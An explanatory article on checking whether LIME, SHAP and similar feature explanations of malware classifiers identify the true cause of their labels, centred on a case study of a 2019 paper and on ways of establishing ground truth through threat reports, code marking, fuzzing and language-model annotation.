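# Checking whether feature explanations of a malware classifier recover the true cause of its labels

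## Malware classifiers, their labels and feature explanations

A malware classifier is a machine-learning model that takes a computer program as input and classifies it, usually as "malicious" or "benign". Some classifiers also assign a malicious program to a family, a group of programs that descend from the same source code. Security companies use these models because new programs arrive faster than people can examine them. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (Dambra, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports that the testing institute AV-TEST and the antivirus company Kaspersky each registered over 400,000 new malicious programs a day in 2022.

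A trained malware classifier outputs a label without explaining it, so researchers apply post hoc explanation methods, which analyse its output without changing the classifier. These methods usually produce attributions, which give each input feature a number for its contribution to a single prediction. Even if the highest attributions fall on features related to file encryption, an analyst still needs to check whether the classifier identifies ransomware by its behaviour. The explanation may misdescribe the classifier, and the classifier may have used irrelevant features to reach a correct label.

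### Static and dynamic features

Static features are read from a file without running it. Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Malware Detection*, sort them into three levels: the raw bytes, the metadata of the file format, and the code that a disassembler recovers. The static features in the Windows classifiers of Dambra and colleagues included 29 numbers from the headers (the blocks that tell Windows how to load the program), 3,732 functions that a program may import from the operating system, 10,402 text strings and 13,000 short byte sequences. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, released a public collection of more than 3.2 million files. Each Windows program in it is described by 2,568 numbers, including some for details of its digital signature and for warnings about malformed parts of the file.

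Some of these features hint at behaviour. For example, a program that imports an encryption function can probably encrypt data. Many others have little to do with behaviour. Mohammed and Zhang (2026) point out in *Beyond the Wrapper* that many metadata fields reflect the compiler, the build tools or the programmer's working environment.

Dynamic features come from running the program in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what the program does. Dambra and colleagues ran each sample for up to five minutes on a virtual Windows 10 computer, set up with popular applications and common file types to resemble a real user's desktop. They logged each program's calls to Windows and turned them into features such as the names of files it opened, the registry keys it wrote (entries in the Windows settings database), the processes it started and the internet domains it contacted. *What Malware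 Actually Does* (2026) uses a similar list of features.

Such records are much closer to behaviour, but only if the program misbehaves during those few minutes. Malware often checks whether it is running in a sandbox, or waits for instructions from a server that no longer exists. In over half of the families that Dambra and colleagues studied, an average of 77 percent of the samples had missing values among the file, registry, service and process features. This helps to explain why static features, though further from behaviour, gave more accurate classifiers than dynamic ones. At telling malicious from benign programs, their best models reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) of 0.957 with static features and 0.926 with dynamic features. The gap was wider for naming the family, at 0.848 against 0.704.

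### Packing

Packing compresses or encrypts a program's contents and adds a short routine that restores them in memory when the program runs. The simplest packers, such as the widely used UPX, unpack the original program all at once and then jump to it. The file on disk contains the unpacking routine and a block of compressed or encrypted bytes. According to Mohammed and Zhang, packing affects static features by altering the entropy of the file's sections (how random their bytes look), changing the table of imported functions, and possibly rewriting or removing the record of the tools that built the program.

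How much packing hides depends on the packer. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020), in *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, wrote a packer that encrypts the entire original program, so only the static features computed from the encrypted block differ between files. A classifier they trained on such files could not tell malicious from benign. Off-the-shelf packers hide less. Most keep the headers of embedded archive files, for instance, and such remnants can help a classifier even though they don't describe anything the program does.

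Software companies pack their products to protect intellectual property and prevent licence abuse, so packing does not prove that a program is malicious. In three years of samples from a commercial security vendor, Aghakhani and colleagues found packing in 75 percent of the malicious programs and as many as half of the benign ones.

### Where labels come from

Researchers need labelled programs to train a classifier, but they rarely assign the labels by studying the programs. They usually derive them from VirusTotal, an online service that scans a file with about 70 antivirus products. VirusTotal returns a count of detections but no overall verdict, so researchers have to choose a threshold. *MH-1M* (2025), a dataset of Android apps, recommends labelling an app as malware if it has at least four detections. EMBER2024 requires five detections by products with no known business ties to each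 other, accepts a file as benign only if no product flags it in a scan at least 30 days after its first submission, and excludes everything in between. An app with exactly four detections is therefore malware under MH-1M's rule but excluded under EMBER2024's, though its behaviour is the same.

Family names often come from the same antivirus scans. Antivirus companies use different names for the same family, so a tool such as AVClass2 standardises the names and takes the most common one. ClarAVy, which Joyce and colleagues used for EMBER2024, combines the names statistically and gives the result a confidence score.

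Labels can also come from analysts' reports, which are slower to produce. A person takes about ten hours on average to fully analyse an unfamiliar sample. *MOTIF* (Joyce, Amlani and colleagues, 2021) cites this figure to explain why no one labels large collections by hand. Its team instead went through thousands of published reports and collected 3,095 Windows samples from 454 families. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did the same for 8,172 Android samples in *AndroTruth*. These reports describe what the malware does and give the evidence, so they come closest to the true cause of a label, which is the program behaviour that makes the label correct.

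An antivirus vote can contradict a program's behaviour. Aghakhani and colleagues took 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10, packed them with the commercial packer Themida and submitted them to VirusTotal. More than ten products flagged 564 of them. The programs still behaved as Windows system programs, but a dataset with vote-based labels would have labelled them malware. Votes can also miss malicious files. *MALET & Katalina* (2026), a study of macOS malware, reports files with no detections that were later linked to malicious behaviour.

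Even a correct vote that a file is malicious does not show why it is. Joyce and colleagues illustrate the EMBER2024 format with a made-up file that 64 of 75 products detect. Its record gives the family as WannaCry, the behaviour as ransomware, the packer as UPX and the exploit as CVE-2017-0144, the catalogue number of a flaw in Windows file sharing. The ransomware and exploit tags describe what the program does, while the UPX tag describes how it is packed. All of these tags are derived from the wording of antivirus detections. Exploit tags come closest to a cause, but only 2,991 files in the dataset have one, compared with 733,142 that have a behaviour tag. A classifier that learns from the malicious-or-benign label receives none of these tags and can reach high accuracy with any feature that correlates with the label.

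### How LIME explains a verdict

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME). The method is based on the idea that a classifier too complicated to summarise as a whole can still behave roughly like a weighted sum for inputs close to a given one.

An imaginary ransomware program that has never been packed has four notable static features: its header holds no debug information (notes that help programmers trace errors), it imports an encryption function, it contains a cryptocurrency address, and it has unusually few sections. LIME first represents the program as (1, 1, 1, 1), where each 1 means that a feature is unchanged. It then perturbs the input by making thousands of copies with randomly chosen features switched off, such as (1, 0, 1, 0). It converts each copy $z'$ back into a full input $z$ and queries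 the classifier $f$ for its output, $f(z)$, such as the probability that the input is malicious.

Copies that differ greatly from the original reveal little about this particular verdict, so LIME gives each one a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original $x$:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The number $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Finally LIME fits a linear model $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ to the classifier's answers, choosing the coefficients $w$ that make the weighted squared error as small as possible:

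$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

A cap on the number of non-zero coefficients keeps the result readable, and the coefficients that remain are the attributions. A large positive coefficient for missing debug information means that switching that feature off tended to lower the classifier's malware score.

The procedure needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any model. It is also fast. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 perturbed copies to explain a model made of 1,000 decision trees on a laptop in under three seconds. However, no linear model fits well where the classifier's output is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, though the size of the remaining error gives some indication of this.

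LIME can reveal that a classifier relies on a proxy, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the data but isn't what makes it right. In a text classification example from the LIME paper, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which belong to message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism.

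### SHAP and the Shapley formula

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payout among players. Here the players are the features and the payout is the classifier's output. A feature's attribution is the change in output when that feature joins a set of others, averaged over all the sets it could join. If $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are known, the attribution of feature $i$ is

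$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the change from adding $i$ to $S$. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose that the malware score of the imaginary ransomware program is 0.10 when neither feature is known, 0.70 when only the missing debug information is known, 0.20 when only the encryption import is known, and 0.90 when both are known. Missing debug information adds 0.60 if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes second, so its attribution is the average, 0.65. The encryption import adds 0.10 or 0.20, so its attribution is 0.15. The two attributions add up to 0.80, which is the difference between the score with both features known and the score with neither. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They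 proved that, for a fixed definition of an absent feature, only the Shapley formula satisfies both local accuracy and two other reasonable requirements, that absent features get no credit and that a feature never loses credit when its contribution grows.

The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so an exact calculation over thousands of features is generally infeasible. SHAP programs therefore approximate the values or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model. One approximation, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's weighted linear fit with the weights chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values.

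The values 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20 depend on how the method fills in absent features, which it must do because most classifiers cannot run on a partial input. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) stress in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* that the analyst makes this choice and that different choices can give different attributions for the same classifier and file.

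### Cause, reliance and explanation

The true cause of the imaginary ransomware program's "malicious" label is that it encrypts its victim's documents and demands money for the key. Encryption alone would not be enough. For example, *Hardware-Assisted Multi-Stage Ransomware Detection with Adaptive Machine Learning* (2026) compares the SHAP values of a ransomware sample with those of a harmless encryption program, which its detector correctly classifies as benign. A static feature such as an encryption import is at best a sign of the true cause.

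Which features the classifier relies on is a separate question about the model, and one can answer it by changing a feature and checking whether the verdict changes. Suppose that most of the ransomware in the training data happened to lack debug information, while most of the benign software had it. If adding debug information to the ransomware file without changing its behaviour flips the verdict to "benign", the classifier relies on debug information.

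The explanation is the list of attributions. Its faithfulness is how well it matches what the classifier relies on, and its plausibility is how well it matches what an expert expects to see. An explanation that ranks missing debug information first is faithful here, although an analyst would find it odd. One that ranks the encryption import first would look right to the analyst but misrepresent what the classifier relies on. That explanation is more dangerous because the analyst would trust a detector that an attacker could defeat by filling in a header field. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone acts on it.

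A fluent explanation can sound plausible without identifying what caused the classifier's verdict. In *What Malware Actually Does*, a language model receives a summary of the program's recorded behaviour and the classifier's verdict and confidence score, then writes a report that names the three most suspicious indicators. An analyst may well pick the same three, but the language model's input doesn't show which indicators influenced the classifier.

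Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human-provided answers, because these record what a model should have used. In *Position*, Li and Gadyatskaya (2024) also separate the two evaluations for malware detection. However, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) observes that existing tests of faithfulness can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

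A comparison between an explanation and the true cause is therefore hard to interpret on its own. When the two differ, the classifier may rely on a proxy that the explanation correctly reports, or it may rely on traces of the real behaviour while the explanation credits other features. For example, *AdaFedXplain* (2026) applied SHAP to a ransomware detector and found that the most important features were header properties related to resource sections, debug information, operating system compatibility and dynamic linking. None of these properties encrypts files. The ranking could mean that the detector relies on patterns left by ransomware authors' build tools, or that SHAP credited features that merely correlate with the ones the detector uses.

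## A case study in which explanations matched the cause, named a proxy or stayed ambiguous

*To believe or not to believe* (Chen, Yagemann and Downing, 2019) was an early attempt to check explanations of malware classifiers against what the malware does. The team applied LIME to four classifiers. One explanation led them to the software flaw that a family of malicious PDF files exploits. Another highlighted cryptography and web functions, which harmless browsers also use. A third classifier's explanations highlighted so much that the team could not tie them to any behaviour.

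Chen and colleagues published this now-dated study as a five-page paper at a computer vision workshop. They used a 2014 network for recognising photographs, and their checks were informal. The study is still a good worked example because a reader can follow each step from the highlighted pixels to the program's behaviour.

All four classifiers took images as input. Earlier researchers had turned program files into grey-scale images by giving each byte a brightness from 0 to 255, which let them reuse networks trained on photographs. Chen and colleagues instead made images from records of running programs. Anyone can check an explanation of a photograph labelled "dog" by seeing whether the highlighted patch shows a dog. With a malware image, someone must first work out which instructions or function calls produced the highlighted pixels.

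### From highlighted pixels to a flaw in Acrobat Reader

The first case concerned PDF files that attack Adobe Acrobat Reader when opened. Chen and colleagues used Intel Processor Trace, a processor feature that logs the branches a program takes, to record what Reader did while opening each file. They collected 1,249 benign and 1,314 malicious traces, and the malicious files all came from the pdfka family. The team concentrated on indirect control-flow transfers, which are jumps, calls and returns whose destination the program works out as it runs, because an attacker who can tamper with such a destination can divert the program to other code. One minute of Reader's activity contains more than two million of these transfers.

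They turned each trace into a black-and-white picture. First they split the trace into basic blocks, short runs of instructions that end in a branch, and gave every distinct block a number. They then trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network for sequences, to predict which block follows an indirect transfer. They used only benign traces, so the LSTM learned how Reader normally behaves. Each prediction became one pixel, white if it was right and black if it was wrong. For example, if block 40 nearly always follows block 12 in benign traces, the LSTM will predict 40 after 12. An exploit that diverts Reader from block 12 to block 977 will then produce a black pixel.

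To classify the pictures, Chen and colleagues adapted a second network, VGG, which had already been trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They froze some of its layers, added two new ones and trained the result on 80 percent of the pictures. It correctly classified all of the remaining 20 percent, about 513 pictures.

The team then applied LIME to the picture classifier. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues had designed LIME to switch off patches of neighbouring pixels instead of individual features. In the picture of one pdfka trace, LIME marked several spots inside a long black streak as strong support for the malicious label. Chen and colleagues converted these spots back into basic blocks and then into instructions, and found that Reader was making the same indirect call several hundred times in a row. The call's address was in the part of AcroRd32.dll, one of Reader's libraries,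 that reads TIFF images. The best-known flaw in that part is CVE-2010-0188, and online reports about pdfka describe an exploit of this flaw.

After explaining a single trace, the team searched the other traces by hand and found the repeated call in every pdfka trace and in no benign one. They also made benign control files, which are harmless files that share a chosen feature with the malware. These were several PDFs containing ordinary TIFF images. The team traced Reader as it opened them, and none produced the repeated call. If they had, the call would have shown only that Reader was processing a TIFF image, and the explanation would have named a proxy.

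### How well the evidence supports the match

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not conclusively verify the match, because Reader's source code is not public. The official record, NIST's *CVE-2010-0188 Detail*, describes an "unspecified vulnerability" with "unknown vectors" and does not mention TIFF images, which independent analysts linked to the flaw. The blog post *Anatomy of a PDF Exploit* traces the flaw to an integer overflow that occurs when Reader processes a TIFF setting called DotRange. In an integer overflow, a number grows too large for its allotted space and wraps round to a wrong value.

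A pdfka label doesn't establish which flaw a file attacks. Trend Micro's *JS_PDFKA.AP* describes a malicious PDF that has the same family name but exploits a different flaw, CVE-2009-4324, in a function for playing media. The search through every trace was therefore essential.

The filtering in a related study, *Barnum* (Yagemann, Sultana and colleagues, 2019), helps to explain why the traces were so uniform. *Barnum* used the same tracing method on what appears to be the same collection, with 1,250 benign files and 1,314 from pdfka. It started with 2,410 malicious PDFs of various families and kept the 1,639 that misbehaved on a test machine running Reader 9.3, a version NIST lists as vulnerable to CVE-2010-0188. This would have removed any pdfka file whose exploit did not work in Reader 9.3.

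Another problem is that Chen and colleagues looked for a known flaw only after they had seen the highlighted region. *Anatomy of a PDF Exploit* lists six flaws that attackers were exploiting through PDF files at the time, so a region in some other part of Reader might also have led to a plausible flaw. The reports about pdfka make a coincidence less likely, but the case would be stronger if the team had written down the flaw they expected before running LIME.

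The control files show that ordinary TIFF images don't cause the repeated call, but they don show whether an unusual but harmless form would. *Anatomy of a PDF Exploit* reports that the malicious TIFF image sits in an image field of an XML form. In the file that the post dissects, a script generates the image and puts it in the field as soon as the form opens. A harmless TIFF image elsewhere in a document might never reach the same code. Chen and colleagues do not describe how they built their control files, and Yagemann and colleagues report that they could neither find nor create a benign PDF that takes the same path through Reader. A closer control would use the same form and script with a valid DotRange value. The team could also have opened the malicious files in Reader 9.3.1, which no longer has the flaw, to see whether the repeated call disappeared.

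Even if the repeated call occurs only during the attack, it may be a symptom of the exploit. Yagemann, Pruett and colleagues (2021), in *ARCUS*, a later system for tracing attacks back to the underlying bug, point out that an invalid control transfer can occur long after the error that allowed it. In pdfka files, that error is the overflow. The several hundred calls could be the overflow itself, a step in taking control of Reader, or a side effect, and Chen and colleagues do not determine which. In the *Barnum* data, the call appears in no trace outside pdfka, although the collection has ten files from a family named "tiff". If those files attack the same flaw, the call reflects pdfka's way of exploiting it rather than the flaw itself.

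### Explaining a picture of prediction errors

The picture classifier's input showed only where the LSTM had predicted wrongly, not Reader's instructions themselves. The LSTM makes mistakes on any unfamiliar behaviour, harmful or not. The benign traces that Yagemann and colleagues used for training covered only 12 percent of the instructions in AcroRd32.dll, so a harmless document that used a rare function of Reader could also produce a run of black pixels.

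This allows a less impressive reading of the result, in which the classifier relied on the presence of a long black streak, regardless of which part of Reader produced it. LIME would then highlight parts of the streak, and the team would still arrive at the TIFF code, because the exploit had caused the LSTM's errors. The explanation would still be faithful, but it would lead to the right code mostly because of the LSTM.

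The results of Yagemann and colleagues make this reading credible. Without pictures or LIME, they computed the LSTM's average accuracy on each trace and its average confidence when it was wrong, then drew a straight line to separate normal from abnormal values. This rule caught 97.6 percent of the 1,639 malicious PDFs and raised no false alarms on 375 benign ones. When they examined individual traces by hand, they found the same repeated transfer in the pdfka files. LIME may have saved Chen and colleagues some searching, but they did not compare it with inspecting the longest black streak.

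The perfect test accuracy also calls for some caution, because Chen and colleagues do not say whether the benign pictures came from traces used to train the LSTM. If they did, those pictures would contain fewer errors for that reason alone, making the two classes easier to tell apart. This can't account for the whole difference between the classes, since the 375 benign files in the *Barnum* test were new to its LSTM.

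The team did not alter the pictures to test the classifier, which would have shown what it relied on. They could have turned the highlighted pixels white to see whether the verdict changed, or copied the black streak into a benign picture. They also did not measure how much of the highlighted area belonged to the repeated call. Without that measurement, a few green spots inside the streak are weak evidence, because a streak that fills a large part of the picture will overlap with many highlighted patches by chance.

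### Cryptography and web functions as a possible proxy

In the second case, Chen and colleagues classified ordinary Windows programs, using 13,394 malicious samples from 247 families and 5,772 benign ones from the download site CNET. They ran each program for two minutes in a sandbox and recorded its API calls, which are requests to functions that Windows provides. They ran the malware within three days of collecting it, to catch it while it was still active. They counted a program as benign if at most two antivirus companies flagged it.

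The team made three kinds of picture from these records. API-existence pictures show whether a program called each function, API-frequency pictures show how often, and API-sequence pictures show the calls in order. They trained a separate VGG classifier on each kind. All three reached about 95 percent accuracy on held-out samples, and the sequence classifier reached 94 percent. A classifier that labelled everything malicious would have scored 70 percent, because the collection contains more than twice as many malicious programs as benign ones.

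For one malicious sample, LIME's explanation of the existence classifier highlighted functions for cryptography and for HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. Malware often uses both to communicate with a command-and-control server, which sends it the attacker's orders, but Chen and colleagues note that legitimate browsers make the same calls. They took the explanation as a sign that their benign collection lacked some kinds of software, a gap that lets a classifier treat a common activity as evidence of malware.

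The gap may also come from how they recorded the benign programs. Their sandbox simulated mouse clicks, which mainly took the programs through installation. A browser that is only being installed makes far fewer web requests than one in normal use, so adding browsers to the collection would not be enough unless the sandbox also visited some websites.

The proxy verdict is reasonable but untested. Chen and colleagues do not report the sample's family or what it did. If it was ransomware, the cryptography calls could have been part of the true cause. They also did not test the verdict directly by running a set of benign browsers through the classifier to see whether it mislabelled them. They showed only that the highlighted functions are not exclusive to malware.

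The pictures limit how precise any explanation could be. An API-existence picture shows that a program called an encryption function at least once, but not whose files it encrypted or which server it contacted. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of this classifier could list only functions that some harmless programs also call.

### API sequences and an ambiguous result

The explanations of the sequence classifier were harder to interpret. In a sequence picture, each pixel is one function call, and its colour shows which function was called. For a benign sample that the classifier confidently labelled, LIME highlighted large areas as support for the benign label. The most heavily weighted areas contained many calls to FindNextFileW, which moves to the next file in a search, and GetProcAddress, which finds a function's address in a library. Chen and colleagues judged that neither function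 indicates whether a program is benign or malicious.

They found the malicious samples even more ambiguous. In one case, the explanation suggested to them that the classifier had memorised that sample's entire recording without learning any general sign of malware.

"Ambiguous" can mean here that the highlighted areas are too large to single out a cause, or that the highlighted calls don't look like evidence for the label. The second is a judgement about plausibility, and the classifier may still have relied on those calls. The benign recordings consisted largely of installations, and installers search through folders and load libraries. If frequent calls to FindNextFileW and GetProcAddress were typical of installers, the explanation would be faithful, and the calls would be a proxy for the label.

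Memorisation is also only one possible reason for an explanation that covers a whole picture. The evidence could be spread over many calls, or LIME's linear model could have fitted the classifier badly. Chen and colleagues do not report LIME's fitting error, which would have helped to separate these possibilities. A classifier that had only memorised its training data would not normally reach 94 percent on new samples. However, the team does not say that it kept whole families out of training, so the held-out samples may have included close variants of training programs. Changing part of the suspicious sample, or testing an unseen relative of it, would have been more informative.

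Chen and colleagues wanted to see whether explanations could confirm, without expert knowledge, earlier reports that API sequences are a weak basis for detection. The result was inconclusive because the sequence classifier was almost as accurate as the other two, and the team needed expert knowledge to decide that the highlighted calls were uninformative.

The paper is inconsistent about the frequency classifier. Chen and colleagues call the explanations for both API frequencies and API sequences ambiguous in the abstract and introduction. In the body, they write that frequencies and existence gave similar insights, then describe the cryptography and HTTP calls. The only figure for this result comes from the existence classifier, so readers cannot tell which version is right.

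The contradiction matters more because the study did not count its outcomes. Chen and colleagues present four explanations, one for a PDF trace, one for API existence and two for API sequences. They do not say how many others they inspected or how they chose these four. The paper therefore shows that all three outcomes can occur, but not how often.

One of the team later worked on the related task of finding malicious components in programs. In *DeepReflect*, Downing, Mirsky and colleagues found 80 percent of these components, compared with 43 percent for CAPA, a tool that relies on known signatures. Their method also outperformed SHAP and did not need labelled training data.

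### A procedure based on the study

The steps that Chen and colleagues took, together with the ones they left out, suggest a general way to check an explanation against the true cause:

1. Find out what the malware does from evidence that does not involve the classifier, such as analysts' reports. Write down the true cause before looking at any explanation.
2. Train the classifier and measure its accuracy on new samples. If the input comes from another model, as the PDF pictures did, keep the test samples out of that model's training data too.
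3. Explain a random selection of verdicts, including benign ones.
4. Trace each highlighted region back to the instructions, calls or bytes that produced it. If the region covers most of the input or cannot be tied to a behaviour, record the explanation as ambiguous.
5. Compare the behaviour with the true cause. Measure how much of the highlighted region belongs to that cause, and how much of a random region of the same size would.
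6. Search all the samples for the highlighted behaviour. It should be present in the malware that shares the true cause and absent from the benign programs.
7. Create benign control files that resemble the malware as closely as possible but lack the true cause. For pdfka, this means the same form, script and image field with a valid TIFF image. If the highlighted behaviour also appears in these files, it is at best a proxy.
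8. Change the highlighted feature, keep everything else the same, and check whether the classifier's output changes. If it does not, a match with the true cause reveals little about how the classifier reached its verdict.

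## Establishing the true cause and scoring the match

To check an explanation against the true cause, researchers must first establish that cause from evidence outside the classifier. This can take more than a working day for a single program, and most researchers have skipped the step or used a quicker substitute. In a 2024 review of explainable malware detection, Li and Gadyatskaya found only one study that had measured how well explanations agree with a human account of the malware.

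### Reverse engineering and threat reports

That study, *Why an Android App is Classified as Malware?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), introduced XMAL, an Android malware classifier that also produces a short description of the malicious behaviour. To test the descriptions, the team needed to know what 170 malicious apps did. The most direct way to find out is reverse engineering, in which an analyst reconstructs a program's behaviour from its compiled code and from test runs. Analysts at China's National Internet Emergency Center had already examined ten of the apps. The other 160 were ten apps from each of 16 well-known families. For these, the team collected Symantec's and Microsoft's published reports on each family, asked the centre's analysts to examine the apps, and cross-checked the reports with the analysts' findings.

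Analysts miss things even with this slow method. For one app from the FakeInstaller family, the reference account said only that the app sent text messages to premium-rate numbers and received commands from a server. XMAL's description added that the app collected information about the device and kept running in the background. Wu and colleagues rechecked the app and found that it did both. Their scoring rule still counts such additions as errors, because the reference account doesn't mention them.

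Published threat reports take little effort to use, but they usually describe a malware family rather than a particular sample. Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Malaika*, faced this problem when they tested language-model systems that analyse Android malware. A reliable answer for each app would have required an expert to reverse-engineer it, tie every claim to evidence and settle the ambiguous cases, which the team considered beyond the scope of their study. For 20 apps, they instead used the techniques listed for the app's family in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

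A catalogue entry of this kind pools many variants and reports. If it lists 20 techniques and an app uses only five of them, a perfect analysis of that app would appear to miss three quarters of the answer. If the app also used a technique that nobody had documented, correctly finding it would count as a false alarm. The reports may also not be independent of the labels, since some of the companies that publish them make the antivirus products whose votes supply the labels.

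### Marking the malicious code

A report can show that a program steals passwords without identifying which part of the code does it, so someone has to mark the malicious lines or blocks before highlighted code can be scored. In *MOLOT System Card*, Lopatkin, Mitrofanov and colleagues (2026) describe a detector for malicious packages. Packages are reusable code that programmers download from public collections such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Their experts marked the malicious lines in 394 files, all but 21 of them in Python. These files contain source code, which is much easier to read than a compiled Windows program.

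The main difficulty is deciding where the cause begins and ends. In a password stealer, one careful expert might mark only the line that sends the passwords, while another might also mark the lines that find them, encode them and build the server's address. Lopatkin and colleagues do not report how closely their experts agreed, so it is hard to say what score a good explanation should reach.

In *Behavior-Centric Malware Classification with Fine-Grained Malicious Logic Localization*, Baral, Qian and colleagues (2026) reduced the work on compiled Windows programs by turning expert judgement into rules. They inspected about 50 samples from each family, looked for recurring malicious patterns and wrote rules that give code a threat score. The rules then cover the remaining samples with little extra work, but any mistake in a rule recurs wherever the rule applies. The scoring also rescales each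 sample's results to run from 0 to 1, so the most suspicious behaviour in a sample scores 1 even if the sample does little harm.

An experimenter can avoid the marking problem by inserting the malicious code, at the price of studying an artificial case.

### Fuzzing and rule-based tools

Program analysis can replace some of the expert's work. *Hunting for Truth* (Ganz, Rall and colleagues, 2023) uses it to check explanations of classifiers that look for security flaws in ordinary software. Different explanation methods highlighted different code for the same suspected flaw, so the team used directed fuzzing to test which one was right. Directed fuzzing runs a program on many altered inputs and steers them towards a chosen part of the code. Crashes in or near the highlighted code are evidence that the explanation has found a real flaw.

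Fuzzing uses computing time instead of an expert's time, and a crash is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The absence of a crash is much weaker evidence, because the fuzzer may not have found the right input. Fuzzing also concentrates on code that an explanation highlighted, so it is better at confirming a highlighted flaw than at finding one the explanation missed.

Fuzzing suits only some malware. For the pdfka files, the true cause involves a flaw in Acrobat Reader, so a fuzzer could in principle test the highlighted part of Reader for crashes. Ransomware doesn't need to crash anything, so an equivalent test would have to run the highlighted code and watch for another signal, such as documents being encrypted.

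Rule-based tools such as capa take even less effort, and the EMBER2024 collection already includes capa's results. Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, propose using these results as the reference for checking explanations, but have so far published only a protocol. For each file, they would translate the most important features into ATT&CK techniques or similar behaviour categories and compare these with the ones capa found. They note that because the reference comes from a tool, agreement would make an explanation plausible but would not prove it correct.

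The comparison could also be circular, because Alharbi and Syed intend to consult capa's rules when they decide which features indicate which techniques. If a rule links an imported function to a technique, the translated explanation and capa's result could both include that technique because they rely on the same rule, even if the program never called the function.

### Language models as annotators

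Lopatkin and colleagues needed labels for tens of thousands of files, far more than their experts could read, so they tested language models on the files the experts had marked. The two models they chose, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B, found something malicious in 98 and 99 percent of the malicious files. Both raised false alarms on less than 1.5 percent of files from trusted projects.

The models were much worse at finding the right lines. On average, only about 55 percent of the lines marked by either the model or the expert were marked by both. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the nine models at this task, reached 60 percent. When the team added examples and descriptions of each type of malicious activity to the instructions, the average for two models rose from 51 to 57 percent. The team ran this comparison in August 2025, and newer models may do better. Lopatkin and colleagues used the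 models' labels to train a classifier of whole files, but did not consider them accurate enough for training on individual lines.

Qian and colleagues' tests show how much such annotations can vary. They compared their own system, Malaika, with the coding agent Claude Code by running each three times on the 20 apps. Scores are averages per app.

| System | Documented techniques found | Reported techniques that were documented | Average agreement between two runs | Cost per app |
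|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaika with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 68% | 61% | $0.33 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 51% | 59% | 58% | $1.54 |

The agreement column gives the share of techniques named in either of two runs that were named in both. Some of the apparent errors may come from the family-level reference, but others were clear mistakes. For example, one app asked for permission to read text messages and contacts and to use the camera, and Claude Code reported this as an attempt to gain administrator rights.

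A language model that marks whatever looks suspicious may agree with an explanation for the wrong reason. If both pick out an encryption call in a harmless part of the program, their agreement shows that the explanation is plausible, not that it found the true cause. A sensible compromise is to have a model annotate the whole collection and experts check a random sample to estimate the error rate.

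### Wrong labels

A wrong label has no true cause to find. Aghakhani and colleagues packed harmless Windows programs, which antivirus products then flagged as malicious, although no behaviour in the programs made that label correct. A classifier may still reproduce such a label, and an explanation method will still return attributions for it.

Pirch, Warnecke and colleagues (2021), in *TagVet*, worked in the opposite direction, using explanations to check the labels. They ran 5,217 malicious Windows programs in a sandbox and trained a neural network to predict each program's labels from its system calls. They then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output back through its layers to divide it among the inputs. Some of the labels came from the sandbox and described behaviour directly. For "attempts to connect to unavailable TCP servers", the most important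 inputs were the function that opens a connection and the value recording that it had failed. In a random selection of these behaviour labels, every explanation fitted its label.

The results for family labels were less clear. The network identified the AutoIt family partly by a window titled "autoit v3". AutoIt is a scripting language, so the label probably reflects how the malware was written rather than what it does. The team found further evidence for this when they grouped all the programs by behaviour and the 136 AutoIt samples fell into 15 of the 30 groups.

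That second piece of evidence was necessary because the explanations describe a network trained to imitate the labels, not the procedure that assigned them. An odd explanation could come from the network or the attributions even if the label is sound. Harmless quirks can also be legitimate evidence for a family label, because samples in a family share source code. Pirch and colleagues found that 78 percent of samples from the Fareit family paused for exactly 25 seconds. The pause is harmless, but it may well come from their shared code.

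### Several causes, or none in the features

A correct label can have more than one sufficient cause. According to Wu and colleagues, an app from the Geinimi family may upload the user's contacts and location, send messages to premium-rate numbers and install other software. Any one of these would justify the label "malicious". An explanation that points only to the premium-rate messages has found a true cause, but it will lose marks for omitting the others if it is scored against the complete list. It is fairer to group the annotations by cause, then report whether the explanation found at least one complete cause and how many it found in all.

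The opposite problem arises when the classifier's input leaves out the cause. XMAL's input is 158 features, each recording whether an app uses a certain permission or function. XMAL misclassified three of the 170 malicious apps as benign. Two had their malicious code in parts of the app that XMAL doesn't read, and the third lacked the file in which an app declares its permissions, so no explanation of XMAL's output could have identified the hidden behaviour.

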